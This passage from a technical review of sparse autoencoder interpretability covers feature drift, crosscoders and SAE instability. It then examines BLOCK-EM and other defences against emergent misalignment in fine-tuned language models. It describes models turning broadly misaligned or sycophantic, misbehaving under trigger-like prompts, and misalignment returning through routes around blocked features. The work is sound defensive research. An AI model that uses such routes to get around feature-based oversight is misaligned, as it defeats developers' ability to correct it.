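The conclusion that safety training mainly disrupts early layers is weaker still. It rests on a count of 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method lists the top ten features for each direction that switches unusually many features, so these totals only show that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one. According to the table, WildJailbreak changed the features at layer 7 less than the other two large tasks did, and it changed those at layer 22 much more than those at layer 7.

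### How well an old dictionary fits

An SAE can still reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations even if different features are active. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, more than the further 2 to 3 per cent added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

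This might only mean that chat training barely changes the activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error in reconstructing the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the old features captured part of what had changed. Of the features active in either model, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both.

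They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and doesn't need to create new ones. (The next section returns to drift as a possible reason why misalignment comes back after researchers block certain features.)

Galichin and colleagues' main test concerns refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a direction that controls refusal. They chose the 64 base-model features that rose most on harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate this direction as closely as possible. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, but projecting out the approximation cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as projecting out the true direction did. When they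 chose the features by activity in the base model instead, the share fell only to about 70 per cent.

Existing features can account for much of the refusal behaviour, but a similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the direction's squared length unaccounted for. The rest could consist of other existing features or of something that chat training added, and this method cannot distinguish between the two.

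Evidence from mathematical fine-tuning also suggests that models reuse existing features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems and found that 100 features accounted for 25 per cent of the total change in feature strengths at layer 25. Accuracy on other mathematics problems fell quickly when they set the most-changed features to zero, but not when they zeroed random ones. They also put worked solutions in the original model's prompt, without training it. Of the 100 features that changed most in this test, 57 were among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. This suggests that fine-tuning made permanent use of features that the right prompt could already activate.

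This concentration makes it easier to shortlist features, although three-quarters of the change lies outside those 100. Zhang and colleagues also assume, based on earlier work, that each feature keeps its meaning after fine-tuning.

Reusing the original SAE can also fail completely. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify images (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026). The share of variance that the original SAE failed to explain rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than predicting a constant, and only 19 per cent of the original features were still active. When they penalised changes to the activations during training, the unexplained share stayed at 0.23, but feature overlap was only 0.67. Language models under light fine-tuning seem closer to the penalised case. Reconstruction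 error is therefore worth checking first, but a low error doesn't show that the same features are active.

### Concepts the old dictionary lacks

As with the GPT-4o search, a dictionary trained on the original model has no dedicated feature for a concept that fine-tuning introduces. A mixture of old features can usually approximate the concept, but their labels describe their earlier use, and the part they miss ends up in the reconstruction error.

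A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, usually to find such concepts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a version that reads both models' activations on the same token and computes a single list of feature strengths. Each feature has two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

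If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero length. Researchers therefore look for new concepts by comparing the lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the feature exists only in the chat model, 0 means it exists only in the base model, and 0.5 means its directions in the two models are equally long.

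Minder and colleagues found that the standard training penalty, $\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$, creates false "chat-only" features in two ways. In one, which they call complete shrinkage, a concept is much weaker in the base model, and setting its base direction to zero can lower the penalty by more than it raises reconstruction error.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs because the penalty can be the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. With a strength of 1 and two directions of length 1, a shared feature has a penalty of 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature for the same concept have a penalty of 1 each, which also totals 2, so the crosscoder can learn the pair even though nothing about the concept is new.

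To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues scale a feature's chat contribution to fit the base model's activations as closely as possible, then divide that scale by the equivalent number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In a crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained another crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their total strength. One shared feature uses less of this limit than two separate ones, and nearly all the artefacts disappeared. The remaining chat-only features included one for false statements by the user and several for different kinds of refusal.

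To test how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explain, they also passed the base model's activations through the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the crosscoder's features closed 78 per cent of this gap for the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59 per cent over whole responses. Adding the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. The dictionary therefore misses a large part of what chat training changed, so its features cannot be used to label that part.

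A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that is active in new contexts. Suppose the base model already has a feature for apologies, and chat training makes it activate before refusals too. On the tokens before a refusal, the feature is active only in the chat model, so it can look new.

Narrow fine-tuning, such as training on a few thousand pieces of bad advice, is also a problem for crosscoders. The change it makes is small and rare, so it contributes little to the reconstruction loss, and features common to both models take up nearly all the capacity. To address this, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences between the models and add a loss term that requires these features to predict the difference directly. They tested the method on ten models with known quirks, including false beliefs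 about baking, a secret word and emergent misalignment, and in each model found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour when steered. Earlier crosscoders yielded such a feature for only four to six of the ten.

A method designed to amplify small differences could also produce spurious ones, so this one was tested on two identical copies of Llama. The relative lengths of the reserved features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected for identical models. In the misalignment cases, steering the original model with the new feature made it misaligned too. So even a direction found this way may have had its effect before fine-tuning, as #10 did in GPT-4o.

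### Training the autoencoder again

Many features also change when the SAE is retrained from a different random starting point, even if the model stays fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two such SAEs as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

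Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. A feature can therefore have a clear label even if another SAE would not find it, and a model might have a concept that is missing from its SAE's features. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew, which is a reason for caution about single features in very large dictionaries, such as the one with 2.1 million features that Wang and colleagues used. However, Vetter and colleagues found features much like #10 in other models with other SAEs, so the concept may be more robust than any particular feature for it.

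The features that matter most for reconstruction and prediction are more likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. The higher figure is probably due in part to the smaller model and dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in both cases. Most features reappeared in either almost all of the other SAEs or almost none. Switching off stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

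The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Substrings appeared in 38.9 per cent of their labels, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features. This matters because spurious cues are often details of this sort. But the unstable features of different SAEs occupied largely the same region of activation space, so the SAEs seem to divide the same information differently. If so, removing the whole region might give more repeatable results than removing one feature, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this.

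Researchers can also select for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and kept those that recurred most. After brief further training, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly retrained an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, each time keeping only the features that contributed most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds, a core of 197 features remained from a dictionary of about 65,000.

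### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. In a wider dictionary, one general feature can split into several more selective ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, Shi and colleagues describe an apostrophe feature that splits into versions for different contexts. Splitting can hide a spurious cue in a ranking of features, because each narrower feature accounts for only part of the cue's effect.

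Absorption, introduced in the previous section, happens because it reduces the number of active features and their total strength, which is penalized in training. Suppose the perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the directions for "begins with s" and the word "short". On "short", the activation is $w_1 + w_2$. Two separate features would each be active with strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. So the SAE learns a "short" feature that includes the "s" direction, and the general "begins with s" feature stays off for that word.

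The toy networks in *A is for Absorption* (2024) learned this pattern when one feature was active only alongside another. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in real dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

Ablating the specific features as well as the general one would cover the cases the general feature misses, but it would also remove other information. For example, if a feature for "actress" has absorbed the gender direction, ablating it also removes information about the profession.

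### When one activation has several encodings

Even a stable dictionary would not guarantee stable feature strengths. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct the activation (1.6, 0.8) exactly with strengths of 1.6 and 0.8 on the first two directions, or with strengths of 1 and 1 on the first and third. Both encodings use two features, so neither accuracy nor the number of active features favours one over the other.

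In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and the same strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that this is impossible for some dictionaries. Even with the directions fixed, a second encoder can be equally accurate and activate different features.

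In practice, too, SAEs can learn similar directions without activating the same features. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, allowing 40 active features per token. After matching, the directions in two SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.813, but the SAEs shared only about 23 of their 40 active features (an overlap score of 0.398). Two researchers with similar dictionaries could therefore disagree about which features were active on a given biography.

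Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.631 but lowered the score on Spurious Correlation Removal, the benchmark based on SHIFT, from 0.381 to 0.330. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may favour ordinary SAEs, where a strength of zero clearly means the concept is absent. A more powerful encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of only 0.375, so better reconstruction does not by itself make the features more repeatable.

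### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features were less repeatable than others in seven of ten language models, contrary to what one would expect. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

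The cause is that a handful of entries in a language model's activations are enormous on a few tokens, largely regardless of the text. These massive activations help control where the model's attention goes, and they can make a single direction account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations.

An SAE can rebuild this dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and a token's activation is (100, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with strength 100 can rebuild it. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 83.3, also add up to (100, 0), because their second entries cancel. Switching off the first of these two leaves (50, −66.7), which has a large second entry that the original activation lacked. The damage is severe, so the feature looks very important, even though it represents nothing in particular and another SAE would use a different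 set.

Delisle and Tan's measurements support this explanation. In four models, they removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, and this caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

It also explains why the training penalty matters. The pair of features has a total strength of 167, against 100 for the single feature, so a penalty on total strength discourages the pair, while a limit on the number of active features often does not. Adding a small penalty of this kind to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the same kind of penalty causes the false chat-only features in crosscoders.

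Delisle and Tan mention finding spurious features in classifiers as a use of such rankings, but they did not rerun the biography experiment. That experiment ranked features by their effect on a classifier for nurses and professors, so features that damage predictions in general may not have ranked highest. The problem also depends on the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, used in many of the experiments in earlier sections, 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 features had a match.

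Massive activations can also make a poor fit look good. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the overall unexplained share. In Gemma Scope 2, the collection that Chopra used, it was typically about twice the overall share. Anyone checking whether an old SAE still fits a fine-tuned model should therefore measure the error outside the dominant direction.

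The most thorough remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. In crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, the share rose from 3 or 4 per cent to 83–93 per cent. Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68 per cent of features had a match after this correction, so most of the ordinary disagreement between SAEs remains.

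For an existing SAE, it works nearly as well to leave out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more, which excludes at most 4 per cent of the features. Delisle and Tan used the corrected ranking to choose features for switching a sentence's verb between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0 to 31.9 per cent in Pythia-1.4B but stayed below 10 per cent in GPT-2 and Qwen. Replacing the chosen features with their matches from other SAEs changed the success rates by no more than half a percentage point.

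## Blocking features during fine-tuning, and how the misalignment returned

A developer can try to stop fine-tuning from strengthening harmful features, rather than repair a misaligned model afterward. Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu of Carnegie Mellon University tried this in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), using a penalty that applies only during training, so the finished model runs without an SAE or any edit.

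The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The aim was a model that gives bad financial advice but behaves normally on everything else. Few developers would want such a model, but trying to produce one is a demanding test, because a method that simply prevents learning will fail.

### Choosing 20 features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu first fine-tuned a copy of the model without the penalty, and it became misaligned. They compared this copy with the original at layer 20 of 32, using an SAE with about 131,000 features. The search closely follows the one that Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, with the same 44 prompts, but it also covers features that fell:

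1. Diffing: keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Induce-and-repair steering: push the original model along each feature in the direction that fine-tuning moved it, and push the misaligned model the opposite way. Add the increase in misalignment in the original to the decrease in the misaligned copy. Keep the best 40 features that rose and the best 40 that fell.
3. Calibrated ranking: compare the remaining features at the strongest push that stays within the same 10 per cent limit on incoherence, and keep 20.

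A feature scores 25 points if, at its limit, it raises the original model's misalignment from 0 to 15 per cent and lowers the misaligned copy's from 40 to 30 per cent. The 20 chosen features averaged 24 points.

To choose features for their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu also required each feature to have some effect in both models, then ranked the features by repair alone. This made little difference to the results. The requirement excludes purely protective features, such as some that OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

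### A one-sided penalty

During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model in training. The penalty compares the two models' feature strengths on each token of the training answers:

$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\right]$$

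Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its strength in the frozen copy. $K^+$ contains the chosen features that rose when the first copy became misaligned, and $K^-$ contains those that fell. The average is over training examples and answer tokens.

Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has strength 0.5 in the original model. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.9, the penalty is $(0.9 - 0.5)^2 = 0.16$. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.3, the difference is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and there is no penalty. For a feature in $K^-$, decreases are penalized instead, so 0.9 would have no penalty and 0.3 would have a penalty of 0.04.

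The model trains on the sum $L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{block}}$, where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The experiments use values of $\lambda$ up to 100,000 because the changes in the features are tiny. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran extra tests on especially promising features whose average had moved by at least 0.042. A steady rise of that size adds only about 0.0018 to $L_{\text{block}}$, which would barely affect training with $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ it adds 1.8 to the total loss.

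### What the penalty achieved

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 general prompts, separate from the 44 used to choose features. Two language models judged the answers. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 40 per cent. A penalty weight of 1,000 cut the rate to 21 per cent with almost no loss of coherence. At 100,000 the rate fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were incoherent. The models still gave bad financial advice at a high rate.

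The test is so small that a single prompt makes up 3.4 per cent of it. The judges also counted sarcastic, absurd and off-topic answers as incoherent, so a comically villainous answer may not have counted as misaligned. The rise in incoherence at the highest weight could therefore include some misaligned answers.

Freezing layers 21 to 32, so that training could change only the layers up to where the penalty was applied, gave a better trade-off. Misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent, and incoherence stayed near the level of ordinary fine-tuning even at a penalty weight of 50,000.

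Blocking the features also reduced misalignment outside finance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the same 20 features while fine-tuning on six other kinds of bad data: health, legal, career, educational and car advice, and code with security holes. At a penalty weight of 13,000, misalignment was 93 per cent lower on average than without the penalty. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14 per cent in relative terms. The search for features requires a misaligned model, but if the features transfer, those found in one such model can be used to protect later fine-tuning in other fields.

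The same procedure also reduced misalignment substantially in a smaller Llama model and in Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own SAE and features. A list of 42 features did even better on the Llama 8B model. The reported reduction in misalignment for this list ranges from 95 to 98 per cent, and the reported gain on the training task from 25 to 40 per cent, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

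### Do these particular features matter?

A penalty on 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, but this is a weak control because fine-tuning does not change most features. In the four open models that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned, only 7 to 27 per cent of features changed their average activation at all. A random 20 would probably include only one to five that fine-tuning changes, so the penalty would have little to act on.

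The 20 features that changed most are a stricter control, since fine-tuning certainly changes them. Penalising these features, which were selected without steering tests, reduced misalignment much less than penalising the features from the full search. The steering tests therefore improved the selection, as they did in GPT-4o.

The penalty's effect also depends on the direction of change it penalises in each feature. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same 20 features but shuffled which belonged to $K^+$ and which to $K^-$, the penalty worked much less well. Penalising only rises or only falls was also less effective than penalising both. Simply making these features harder to change would not explain these results.

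Misalignment fell as the list of penalised features grew from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at about 13. Penalising only the three features added between 10 and 13 had a weak effect, so no single feature accounted for the reduction. It seems to depend on penalising enough features together.

### Comparison with other defences

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty with four alternatives:

- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use.
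- Preventative steering adds a vector for the bad trait to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn it.
- Test-time steering subtracts a direction from the finished model's activations.
- KL regularisation penalises the model for assigning different probabilities to the next token than the original model did.

Averaged over six domains, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the four alternatives at similar performance on the training task. The result is shown in a chart, and the size of the advantage depends on how well each alternative was set up.

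Inoculation prompting is especially sensitive to wording. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on mathematics problems where the user's proposed answer was always correct, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

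They also used the method against a spurious cue. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings and the rest had low ones. Training on these reviews lowered accuracy on reviews with the opposite pattern, and an instruction to rate reviews about ambience higher recovered most of the loss. The instruction worked better the more precisely it described the cue, so someone has to know what the cue is. BLOCK-EM instead needs examples of the resulting misbehaviour.

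In a separate study, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several defences, including one that BLOCK-EM was not tested against. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The additional defence mixes in harmless conversations, equal to 5 per cent of the training data. They chose conversations to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does, and left out refusals. The table shows percentages averaged over the four data sets.

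| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL regularisation | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The last column measures whether the model still learned the narrow bad behaviour, which BLOCK-EM is also meant to preserve. KL regularisation reduced that behaviour by nearly half, because it penalises every change in the output, including the intended ones. Adding the selected conversations did not reduce it and almost eliminated general misalignment, though the answers were less coherent than with KL regularisation or preventative steering. Adding data can therefore suppress general misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour, without an SAE. These results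 come from single runs on a different model with different judges, so they do not show which method would do better in a direct comparison.

Standard test questions may make all of these defences look more effective than they are. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chats. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rate was 25 per cent. Models trained with inoculation prompts also misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation. BLOCK-EM's tests did not include general questions with financial cues, and a model that still gives bad financial advice, as it was trained to, might well give misaligned answers to such questions.

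### More training brings it back

All the results so far come from one epoch, a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two epochs with a penalty weight of 3,000, about 32 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, not far below the 40 per cent after one epoch with no penalty.

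Misalignment often appears late in ordinary fine-tuning too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved models at intervals while training them on insecure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe version had learned 93 per cent of the task on average. A penalty that only slowed the onset of misalignment would look like a full success after one epoch.

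Stopping fine-tuning early is therefore another simple alternative. It requires regular tests for misalignment but no SAE. However, it may help less with data like BLOCK-EM's. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early avoided misalignment in only 67 per cent of cases when the training data was bad medical advice. They also found that the task and the wider misbehaviour were harder to separate when the training data was closer in meaning to the misbehaviour.

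The blocked features did not simply break through the penalty. Its value stayed near zero throughout the longer training, so on the training answers the 20 features remained about where they had started. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- Drift: fine-tuning changes what the SAE's features mean, so the penalty no longer targets the behaviour.
- Incomplete coverage: the features keep their meanings, but the 20 on the list are not the only ones at layer 20 that can cause misalignment.
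- Bypass: layer 20 stays clean, and layers 21 to 32, which the penalty does not affect, learn to produce the behaviour by themselves.

### Ruling out a bypass

The bypass explanation is the easiest to test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the long training with layers 21 to 32 frozen, and misalignment still returned, so it does not require changes in those layers. The layers may still contribute when they are free to change, since freezing them improved the results after one epoch.

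Activation patching gives more direct evidence. It copies activations from one model into another during a run to see which ones carry a behaviour. The researchers patched the model in which misalignment had returned. As it wrote each new token, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the one the original model computed from the same text. Misaligned answers fell to 0 per cent, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. None of the answers were incoherent, and only 2 per cent were refusals. Since the fine-tuned later layers do not produce the behaviour when they receive the original model's activations, the signal must already be present at layer 20.

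In another test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced activations only on the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time. This reduced misalignment more at layers before the twentieth than at later ones. They treat this as weak evidence because the test did not replace activations on the answer's tokens, but the result is consistent with the earlier evidence.

To check whether the penalty had missed relevant features, the researchers repeated the three-step search, comparing the newly misaligned model with the original. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could still steer the behaviour, with an average score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original list. When they added newly found features to the penalty, misalignment stayed lower over the longer training. They conclude that misalignment most likely returned because the earlier layers had learned to send the signal through features that the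 penalty did not cover.

### How strong is the case against drift?

The evidence against drift is much weaker than the evidence against a bypass. The two findings against drift are that the SAE reconstructed the layer-20 activations well throughout the longer training, and that SAEs often transferred between a base model and its chat version in earlier studies.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even after its features have changed meaning. For example, an SAE might have one feature along $(1, 0)$ for malice and another along $(0, 1)$ for slang. If fine-tuning moves the malicious signal from the first direction to the second, the SAE still reconstructs every activation exactly. The malice feature stays inactive, so the penalty is zero, but the feature still labeled slang now represents malice. In real models, features can also change substantially while activations barely change, as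 Chopra found in a small Gemma model.

The transfer studies have the same weakness, because they mostly measured reconstruction and prediction, and they found at least one model where transfer failed. More importantly, they examined ordinary chat training, which doesn't penalize particular features. BLOCK-EM adds such a penalty, so its combined loss rewards expressing the same behaviour while keeping 20 feature values low. One way to do that is to change what those values track.

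Restoring the original activations at layer 20 would remove the misalignment whether it had moved to other features or the old features had changed their meaning, so the patching results don't show which happened. The repeated search is more informative, because half of its score comes from steering the original model, where no drift can have happened. Any new feature that made the original model misaligned must have been able to do so before fine-tuning, which supports incomplete coverage. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu report only the combined score, so it is unclear how much of the 14 points came from steering the original model.

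A direct test of whether the original 20 features kept their meaning would be to steer the newly misaligned model with them. If pushing them down repaired this model as well as it repaired the first misaligned copy, they probably kept their meaning. The published scores for those features come from the first copy, so they don't show whether steering would work on the new one.

A fourth possibility is that the same 20 features could have grown stronger on unrelated questions. The penalty applies only to answers about finance, so its near-zero value does not rule this out. Measuring the features' strength on the 29 test prompts could check this. The repeated search offers some evidence against it, since it ran on general prompts and Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the features it found as new, though they do not say how many were already on the list.

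Incomplete coverage is still the best-supported explanation, mainly because there is good evidence against a bypass and several results fit it directly. The experiments have not ruled out drift, and drift and incomplete coverage may be hard to tell apart in practice. The slang example could be described either as a feature's meaning drifting or as the list missing the feature that now matters.

### Why a fixed list leaves other routes open

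Activations at layer 20 have 4,096 entries, so many changes to them leave the strengths of all 20 features unchanged. Whether training can use those changes depends on how they affect the later layers.

Suppose the tendency towards malicious answers is $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two numbers in the activation. The smallest change that raises this by 1 has length 1 and moves both numbers. If a penalty holds $x_1$ in place, training can get the same increase by raising $x_2$ by $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. The penalty forces the activation to move further to produce the same misalignment, but does not prevent it.

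The same reasoning applies to a longer list of blocked readings. If they account for a share $s$ of the squared length of the direction that matters, the remaining route requires a change $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ times as large as it would with nothing blocked. Covering 90 per cent makes the change 3.2 times as large, and covering 99 per cent makes it 10 times as large, but only complete coverage closes the route. Real models respond in more complicated ways, but this simplified account is consistent with a penalty that works well for one epoch and then gradually fails.

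The penalty also doesn't apply until a feature switches on, so fine-tuning can move an activation towards the feature's threshold in the SAE's encoder without being penalized. Nor does the penalty cover anything in the reconstruction error.

Training continues to push the model towards routes around the blocked features if broad misbehaviour makes the task easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn to misbehave only in the field covered by their training data, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. BLOCK-EM penalises one way of reaching the general solution without making the narrow one easier to learn.

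The expanded list contained 100 features, drawn from the first search and the search on the newly misaligned model. Blocking them led to less misalignment than blocking the original 20 at every stage of the longer training and at every penalty weight tested, but some misalignment remained.

The improvement may have come more from the longer list than from the source of the new features. In one-epoch tests of 15 lists, longer lists generally reduced misalignment more, while lists of the same size from different sources performed about equally well. A fair control would block 100 features from the first search alone and train for the same number of epochs. If that list did as well, the repeated search would have been unnecessary, though 20 features would still have been too few.

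Beyond a certain size, longer lists also tended to reduce performance on the training task, and combining a long list with a high penalty weight could destabilise training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest applying the penalty at several layers or adjusting its weight during training. Moving the penalty to the last layer worked much worse, although the SAE there came from the base model and did not match the chat model exactly.

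A list of features to block may also fail to cover a different kind of fine-tuning. BLOCK-EM used LoRA throughout, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B. They found a direction that causes broad misalignment, but whether fine-tuning used it depended on the training method. Features found in a LoRA model may therefore be the wrong ones to block in full fine-tuning, where every weight can change.

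## SAE features compared with prompts, probes and difference vectors

SAE features outperformed the alternatives in the BLOCK-EM and SteerRM studies, but each study dealt with one kind of problem, and its researchers set up the alternatives themselves. In broader comparisons, covering hundreds of concepts or datasets, the alternatives have mostly performed better.

### What the rivals need

The simplest alternative to SAE features is a prompt. A developer can tell a chatbot to mention baseball or to stop flattering people. This requires only a description of the concept and a model that follows instructions. Prompting would not have helped with the biography classifier, which outputs a probability and takes no instructions.

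That classifier is itself an example of a linear probe, which computes the probability that a text contains the concept as $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, and learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. A difference vector is simpler still:

$$v = \bar x_{\text{with}} - \bar x_{\text{without}}$$

A difference vector is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. A developer can add the vector to the model's activations to strengthen the concept, or project it out of them to remove the concept.

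A probe and a difference vector can point in different directions. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first number in a two-number activation, and an unrelated property adds the same random amount $n$ to both numbers. The activation is $(1 + n, n)$ with the concept and $(n, n)$ without it. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels $n$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. The difference vector is $(1, 0)$, which is what the concept adds. Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

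Prompts, probes and difference vectors all require someone to name the concept in advance, and probes and difference vectors also need examples. An SAE learns its directions before anyone names a concept, but it requires a large training run and may have no feature for the concept someone wants.

### AxBench

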